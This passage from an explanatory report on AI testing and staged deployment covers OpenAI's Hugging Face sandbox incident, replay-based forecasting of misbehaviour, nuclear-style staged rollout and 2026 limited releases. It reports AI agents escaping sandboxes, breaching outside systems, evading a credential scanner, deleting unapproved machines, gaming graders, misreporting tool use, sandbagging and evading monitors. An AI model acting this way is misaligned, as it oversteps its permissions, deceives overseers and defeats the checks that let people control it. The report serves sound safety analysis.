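The incident at OpenAI was a different kind of failure, in which a test reached real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes security tests that the company ran in July on several models, mainly one for internal use only. The sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated, was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. The agents nevertheless used previously unknown flaws to get past the sandbox's restrictions, shared information with one another, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, a primary cause was that the agents tried to cheat on the tasks by finding solutions elsewhere.

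A false belief about the surroundings explains this behaviour less well than it explains the Mythos 5 run. Some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others recognised the same thing and refused to take part.

Metagaming also kept some agents working after they had obtained the correct answer to their task, because they thought the scoring program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the days of extra work could not raise their score. Measuring whether a model reasons about its grader is therefore useful even when the model misunderstands it.

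Part of the behaviour depended on the test set-up. OpenAI had run the models without many of the protections that it gives its customers, to find out what the models could do. In its own test after the event, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with the instructions and supporting software of ordinary ChatGPT. If this result is right, the rate in the July tests would greatly overstate the rate in ChatGPT. The July rate was still the relevant one for deciding how strong the sandbox had to be.

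OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the July tests. The company later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

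### Testing the isolation itself

The claim that nothing in a test can affect the outside world needs evidence like any other. Anthropic's basic failure was in verification. The specification called for no internet access, and checking the connections before the exercise began could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI had checked its sandbox, but not against everything its new agents could do. An earlier model's failure to escape would have been poor evidence that the sandbox could contain them, just as engineers learn little about experienced crews by testing inexperienced ones.

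Watching agents for escapes is a slow way to find a faulty sandbox. A tester who picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all six in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. Those 1,000 runs could all have looked safe because no agent tried the connection to real systems. Checking the network directly would have found the connection without waiting for an agent to use it.

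The wording that Singh and colleagues propose for sandbox claims would help here too. A tester could state that agents of a certain capability can't reach outside systems if certain connections are closed and certain shared software has no unknown flaws. The second assumption is hard to defend for an agent that is good at finding flaws. The test is often meant to measure that skill, so the tester can't safely assume a level of it when building the sandbox. Separate barriers help, as they do in a nuclear plant, if one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

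Realistic details make an agent less likely to recognise a test, but they can also make it harder for the agent to notice when it has reached a real system. Anthropic points out that security exercises routinely contain realistic targets, so a target that looks real may still be part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had stated clearly which systems they were allowed to attack. Such instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but they wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where some agents suspected that they were exceeding their task and continued anyway.

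Both companies plan closer monitoring of evaluations. OpenAI is also building tools that continuously test its isolation against simulated attacks. When one of the most serious alerts occurs, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

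## Forecasting an AI model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer with an older model already in use can forecast how a new model will behave after release by replaying the openings of past real conversations and having the new model respond. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues studied the method on ChatGPT's GPT-5 series. The mix of requests comes from real use, and GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

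### From an old conversation to a forecast

The shop could use the method on its refund agent as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of customers' messages from recent conversations with the old agent. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes everything after it.
2. The new agent writes the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the live system.
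3. The shop searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that it hasn't seen before.
4. It adds any that it finds to its list of known problems, fixes a rule for recognising each problem, and counts. If 30 of 100,000 replies promise money the shop doesn't owe, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, it applies the same rules to the new agent's real conversations and compares the rates.

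The grading rules have to stay the same after release, because a stricter rule would make an accurate forecast look too low. In OpenAI's study, each rule is a set of instructions to another AI model, which grades the final reply.

The new agent writes only the last reply in each replay. The old agent wrote the earlier ones, and the shop doesn't learn how the customer would have answered the new agent. For example, the new agent might ask so many questions that customers lose their temper, and the replays wouldn't show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

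The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they reply. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to claiming unfinished work was complete. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results describe only part of ChatGPT use, and people who keep their data private may ask about different things.

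For the first three releases, the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 results use these later forecasts.

### Will a behaviour become more common?

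The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in its launch decisions. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Replays right | Challenging prompts right |
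|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The replays did much better than the challenging prompts on large changes, which matter most to a decision about release. On small changes, neither method did much better than chance. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism, where both models had passed every prompt. These ties can't show which model will fail more often, and the researchers counted them as errors.

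Before release, though, nobody knows which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, so a developer can only sort the results by the size of the forecast change. On the rounded published figures, the replays forecast 12 changes of at least 1.5 times and got the direction right in 10. This is still a good result, and it is more useful to someone who has to act on a forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists 92% accuracy among its key points but omits that this figure applies only to large changes. Accuracy over all 27 comparisons was 74%.

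### How common will it be?

Replays can also be used to forecast the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

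The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that preserves these differences will correlate strongly with the real rates. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

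Williams and colleagues had registered a direct test against that simple alternative. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases they later observed. For a forecast rate p, and K cases among N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The replays scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two sets of forecasts were interchangeable, a result at least this favourable to the replays would occur about two times in three. The study therefore gives no evidence that the replays were more accurate overall than forecasts that assumed no change.

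The replays did better in the first three categories below and worse in the last three. Rates are in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
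| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been valuable because it anticipated a threefold rise in how often the model invented or misreported what its tools had done. The last forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This forecast would have badly misled developers into thinking the problem was nearly solved. Calculator hacking actually became three times as common, and its real rate was 21 times the forecast.

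A few common behaviours largely determine the average score. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the replays ahead of the old rates, and excluding lying about tools would have put them much further behind. The researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like worse predictors than they were. Even before the correction, the replays' advantage wasn't statistically significant.

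The replay forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. The first comparison is somewhat biased against the old rate, because it includes only cases where the old rate was bound to be wrong. But those are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, and the old rate cannot predict a change.

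The replays also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live system properly. These are the problems of case mix and fidelity again. Williams and colleagues separated them after the release by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2:

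forecast ÷ real rate = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

- A is GPT-5.4's rate when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast.
- B is its rate when replaying its own conversations.
- C is its real rate.

Only the openings differ between A and B, so A ÷ B measures the effect of changes in the conversations. B and C use the same model and the same mix of conversations, so B ÷ C measures the effect of the replay environment. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

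The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking must have come from the environment.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a software difference, since they had generated the replayed replies through a different system from the one that served ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search run weeks later may return different pages or fail in a different way. Calculator hacking depends on the browser, so it could be especially sensitive to such differences, though the study doesn't trace the cause of that miss. A commenter on a forum post by Williams and colleagues says that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files make a model mention being tested, and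 suggests that this explains why replays without simulated tools produce fewer such mentions than real use.

The largest errors came from the environment, which is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay system but can't control what people ask. But the small effect of the openings may not last. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, so people had little reason to use them very differently.

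Behaviour also changed while a single model was in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions during these periods, so the researchers can't attribute all this variation to users. They sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

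Before release, a developer can check part of the environment by rerunning the old model on its past conversations, since its real rates of unwanted behaviour are already known. OpenAI did this before releasing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Replays of GPT-5.5 differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared replays of the new model with replays of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel. Errors don't cancel if the new model reacts differently to a flaw in the environment. For example, a browser that responds too neatly may affect only a model inclined to misuse it.

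### Simulating files and services

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but a coding agent's session may include hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs and contact other services. By the time of the replay, the files have changed, and an unreleased agent can't safely use the live services.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over in the replay, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. This tool simulator could draw on four kinds of extra information:

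- The original run. If the new agent gives the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. Commands that don't need outside systems can then run for real.
- A database of past tool calls and responses, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

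Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged the realism. It was given the shared opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation used all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The low first figure shows that the judge could recognise a crude imitation, so its later difficulty in telling the runs apart reflects an improvement. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, and a different judge might notice faults that this one missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 47.5% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in the later study, the figure was 42%. The simulation may have become less convincing,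 or the newer model may have been a better judge.

Even a perfect score from a perfect judge wouldn't guarantee a good forecast. Suppose the payment-system timeout that leads the refund agent to pay twice occurs in one of every 1,000 real refunds. A tool simulator that never produced this timeout would still be realistic in 999 runs out of 1,000, so the judge could do little better than guess which runs were simulated. But the forecast for 100,000 refunds would be zero double payments, when about 100 would occur.

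A response can also look realistic and be wrong. If the agent checks whether a file exists, "yes" and "no" may both be believable, but one could lead to a harmless edit and the other to a deletion. The original run contains the answers to many such questions, as long as the new agent follows the same path. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when the agent does something substantially different. A new kind of misbehaviour would probably involve such a difference.

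Comparing rates is therefore a better test than asking a judge. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex work, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real runs ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This is good evidence that the simulator works for GPT-5.4, but it may not work as well for a new model that behaves differently.

### Forecasts for later models

The GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, included new forecasts but described the method as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI could not later check those forecasts fairly because it had changed the replay system too much for the real rates to be comparable. Improving the system was sensible, but a developer that changes it before every release may never build a record of how accurate its forecasts are. A developer could avoid this by keeping the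 old system and running both versions for one release.

The replays of staff coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would severely misbehave more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines severe misbehaviour as behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

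OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is one of the most useful results so far because it concerns serious misbehaviour by an agent, not just what a chatbot writes. But some of the openings came from work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test didn't depend entirely on an older model's conversations. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' coding work differs from its customers' use.

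### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had shared them in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

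This result is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in the replayed conversations and in real use, although the people who wrote those messages had never used a model that did this. Requests written before a fault appeared can therefore still reveal it, provided they create the right opportunity.

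WildChat was much less useful for behaviour connected with agents. In six categories, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all eight categories of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are only a greeting.

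Companies usually don't publish their models' full written reasoning, which also makes forecasting harder for outsiders. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

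### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then giving each of them less weight in the total. That requires some idea of where the failure might occur, so OpenAI still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke rare, severe failures.

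Finding a new kind of failure also depends on recognising it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But the researchers showed this afterwards, and for only one fairly common behaviour. They found no new type of failure in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and conclude that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes the search catches every type that appears at least ten times.

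A test in the GPT-5.5 system card suggests that this assumption may be optimistic, although the test used a different monitor. OpenAI removed each known type of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still flagged it. The monitor rated 95% of the severe cases at least one level below severe, but rated less than half as severe. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated severe, so they could have missed many of these cases.

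Old conversations also contain only what people asked an old model to do. If the new refund agent can also cancel subscriptions, no past customer will have asked for that, and even a million replays may not show how it handles such requests. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a large change in what a model can do. For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI has turned failures from real use into new tests, which helps prevent a failure from recurring but only after someone has experienced it.

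### Graders and outside checks

The comparison after release checks the forecast against the grader's count in real conversations, which may be wrong. If the grader misses half of the improper refunds, the shop could forecast 30 per 100,000, count 30 after release and consider the forecast perfect, while the true rate is 60. For fabricated facts, the category that worsened the replays' average score the most, OpenAI says the grader has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the cases it flags are false alarms.

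Like the monitors for evaluation awareness, many graders for misaligned behaviour depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fall in measured deception from Sol to Astra might only mean that the grader had less evidence.

All the comparisons with real rates come from OpenAI, which also built the models, wrote the graders and holds the conversations. It has published results that don't favour its method, including the failed comparison with GPT-5.2's rates and the corrections that weakened its case. That makes the findings more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the comparisons that use private data.

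In one comparison across companies, Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to grade 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat requests. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the grading with o3 and found almost no change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

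An outside group with secure access could first check the grading by labelling a random sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations, including some that the graders had passed, and estimating how many cases the graders missed. Another developer could register forecasts for its next model and publish how accurate they were compared with reusing the old model's rates.

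## Staged deployment and monitoring after release

Replaying old conversations can't show how people will respond to a new model, or what will happen when its actions reach live systems. A developer can learn this only from real use, where mistakes may hurt people. Staged deployment limits the harm by increasing a system's exposure in steps, with stated conditions for moving on, stopping or going back. New nuclear reactors are started up in much the same way.

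### Starting a new reactor

The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), also called Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes a start-up test programme that the agency's staff will accept. Its aims include checking the plant's design, its construction and the computer models that predict how it will respond to accidents. The plant's staff also learn to run the plant and try out their operating and emergency procedures. Plants have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before loading fuel and three months for tests afterwards.

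| Stage | What the plant tests | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Before fuel loading | Pumps, valves, alarms and procedures, without nuclear heat | Staff evaluate the results, then repair and retest whatever failed |
| Fuel loading | Whether the reactor stays safely shut down as workers add fuel | Staff compare neutron readings with predictions |
| First chain reaction | Whether it begins at the predicted control-rod position | Staff follow a prepared plan if the prediction is wrong |
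| Low power, normally under 5% | Equipment that needs the reactor's heat, such as steam-driven pumps | Staff approve the low-power results |
| Rising power | How the whole plant responds to changes and disturbances | Staff approve the results at each hold point, at about 25%, 50% and 75% power in a pressurised-water reactor |

For the tests at rising power, the guide calls for predictions based on the plant's actual condition instead of the pessimistic values in the accident analysis. Pessimistic predictions would be a weak check on the computer model, because the plant could easily do better than predicted even if the model were wrong.

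Faults are easier to fix while the reactor has produced little power, because fewer radioactive products have built up. Under the guide, plants should also schedule the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For example, staff test the system that shuts the reactor down before they start the first chain reaction.

If something looks wrong, operators can usually lower the power. In some boiling-water reactors, engineers watch for vibration that could damage the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam. If the data suggest the dryer might reach a structural limit, operators reduce power and engineers reassess the loads before continuing.

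The last tests include shutting off the turbine at full power. But the guide rules out tests in conditions that the safety analysis hasn't covered, and nobody deliberately breaks a coolant pipe as a test. A successful start-up shows that the computer models predict ordinary disturbances well, but their predictions for severe accidents still extend beyond the conditions measured at the plant.

### Monitoring operators after start-up

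The NRC's model for reviewing control-room design also covers the period after start-up. An earlier edition, *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, lists human performance monitoring as the last of twelve review elements, and the 2012 edition keeps it. Integrated system validation tests a few crews on the design as it stands then. In later years, experienced operators retire, and the plant changes its displays and procedures. Monitoring can show whether crews still perform as well as the validation crews did.

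Much of the evidence has to come from the simulator again, because real emergencies are rare. A plant could repeat some of its validation scenarios every few years and look for slower responses or more missed steps. This would reveal a decline, but it wouldn't measure the gap between the simulator and the plant.

The plant also needs a rule for what to do when performance declines, so that managers don't leave known weaknesses uncorrected, as they did at Millstone.

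### Stages for the refund agent

The shop could begin by having its new refund agent read real requests as they arrive and only record what it would do, while staff or the old agent deal with the customer. This tests the new agent on the real mix of requests without putting any money at risk. But as in a replay, the customer never answers the new agent and the payment system never receives its instructions, so the shop learns little about how the agent handles long conversations or payments that time out halfway through.

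Next, the agent might serve a randomly chosen 1% of customers and pay refunds of up to $20, with a person approving anything larger. The shop could then raise the share of customers, and later the refund limit. Changing one at a time makes it easier to find the cause if failures increase. Each limit also restricts what the shop can learn. For example, while a person approves the large refunds, the shop learns how well the agent and that person handle them together, but not how the agent would handle them alone.

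Before each step begins, the shop should write down the condition for that step, including how many requests the agent must handle, which failures count, and how long to wait for complaints. A vague condition is easy to declare met once managers have announced a launch date.

Going back to the old agent takes preparation too. The shop has to keep it in working order, and staff have to practise switching back to it and handling half-finished refunds.

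### How large each stage should be

Suppose, as an invented example, that the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger once in every 10,000 requests. If the requests are independent, then

P(at least one leak in n requests) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

The last column of the table gives the chance that the shop finds out about a leak if its monitoring detects only one leak in five.

| Requests in the stage | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that the shop notices one |
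|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In a stage of 1,000 requests, the shop would probably see no leaks and learn very little. A clean run of 30,000 would be good evidence that leaks are rarer than one in 10,000 requests, but only if the monitoring works. If leaks do occur at that rate and the monitoring detects one in five, the shop has a 55% chance of detecting none in the 30,000 requests and moving on to a million, where it can expect about 100 leaks.

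To have a 95% chance of noticing a leak with the same monitoring, the shop would need a stage of about 150,000 requests, in which the agent would leak about 15 addresses. With perfect monitoring, the shop would need only 30,000 requests, in which the agent would leak about three. Improving the monitoring is therefore much better for customers than making the stage larger.

The shop can test its monitoring by planting fake leaks in the records and counting how many the monitoring finds. If the shop plants 50 and the monitoring finds them all, the formula for a run with no failures gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of leaks it would miss. This limit applies only to leaks like the planted ones.

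Delays in detecting a fault also increase the harm. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and the first complaint takes two weeks to arrive, the agent will have leaked about 14 more addresses by then.

The zero-failure bound of about 3/n can also help the shop to choose the size of the next stage. After a clean stage, the next one could bring, on average, up to this many failures:

3 × (requests in the next stage ÷ requests in the clean stage)

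Going from 30,000 clean requests to a million could therefore lead to about 100 failures, while a tenfold increase could lead to 30 and a doubling to six. Thirty small overpayments might be acceptable, but even six leaked addresses may be too many. In that case, the shop could have the agent only draft replies, without sending them, for several hundred thousand requests, or design the system so that the agent never sees an address.

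### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI began with limited, monitored internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI reported that the model misbehaved during this stage in ways that the existing evaluations had missed.

In one run, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised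 pieces and joined them later.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step of a plan can look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause the work until the user reviews it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

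This is an unusually full account of going back a stage and trying again. But OpenAI didn't publish how many people used the model, how many tasks it replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, or what result would have kept the model offline.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If the time-out influenced the rating, the rating depended partly on luck.

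### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached it.

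The first stage was again inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted use for a period before letting more staff use Astra as a coding agent. This experience shaped how OpenAI later monitored Astra's work for customers. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through another company's software simply stops.

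On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies the first group as members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities separately, first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

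The evidence for release came largely from tests. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, along with decoy targets they were not supposed to attack. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and that Astra never did. The launch post gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

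*Path to Astra* defines the Critical level and reports OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It doesn't give a failure rate that Astra had to stay below at the first organisations before others could use it. A few days can be enough to collect many requests but leave little time to discover harms that develop slowly or to investigate complaints.

Astra may also make failures harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in some tests the model hid that it was deliberately underperforming, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage. In most of these tests OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show how often it would do this in ordinary use, but they do make a clean monitoring record less reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's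 staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, though this may be partly because Astra is harder to monitor.

### Other limited releases in 2026

OpenAI had also restricted the first release of GPT-5.6, in June, at the request of the Trump administration. McNeal (2026) writes in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that only a small group of partners received the model at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". These approvals determine which customers get access, but they don't measure how the model performed for earlier customers.

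Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September but withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users came from Google's Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and restricts the model to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers.

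*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to safety at the time of the wider release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes several of the safeguards, including a monitor that reads an agent's actions and reasoning to block violations. It also reports that Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of tests. This figure comes from testing, not from the two weeks of limited use.

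Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's claim that Argon increased the code that agents submitted inside the company by more than 35%, while the number of changes that had to be reversed fell by nearly a third. Reversals are worth monitoring, although counting them misses faults that nobody noticed. Neither Digital Trends nor Punto Informatico reports any result that Argon had to achieve before Google widened access.

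In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that all of them were to receive GPT-6 Cyber "over the coming weeks". The more capable model therefore started with fewer users, which limits the possible harm even if the first stage provides little new evidence.

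These releases seem to have been only partly a test, and partly a way to control who received powerful tools. The companies may have had measured conditions that they didn't publish, perhaps because the details would help attackers. But without published conditions, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a stage or the planned time ran out.

### Early users and later updates

A vetted security company is unlikely to use a model as an ordinary customer would, and even less likely to misuse it. A first stage without problems among such users may therefore be weak evidence that the next stage will go well. Suppose the refund agent leaks an address in one of every 1,000 requests that include a forwarded email, and that 1% of requests from invited early users include one, compared with 10% of requests from customers in general. A stage of 30,000 requests from invited users would have only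 a 26% chance of producing a leak, compared with 95% for the same number of requests from a random sample of customers.

A shop can solve this problem by choosing customers at random, which also allows a fair comparison with the old agent over the same period. Random selection is a poor solution for a model that can attack computer systems, because a random sample of the public might include attackers. A developer who vets the first users instead needs other evidence about misuse, such as tests by people who try to break the safeguards.

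The system may also change between stages. Under Regulatory Guide 1.68, plants should retest any system that they repair or modify during or after the tests that precede fuel loading. AI developers change their products far more often. By the end of September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had updated the system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The underlying model was the same, but an agent that runs all the time has opportunities to fail that don't arise in a short chat.

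Safeguards can also change after release. After restoring access to its long-horizon model, OpenAI kept adjusting the new monitoring to interrupt people less often. The company says this didn't weaken the safeguards, and users may take alarms more seriously when fewer of them are false. But the weeks without a serious incident include time under stricter settings, so not all of them are evidence that the later settings work. A developer could rerun the planted failures after each adjustment and return to an earlier deployment stage if the monitoring catches fewer of them.

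### Harm during the first stage

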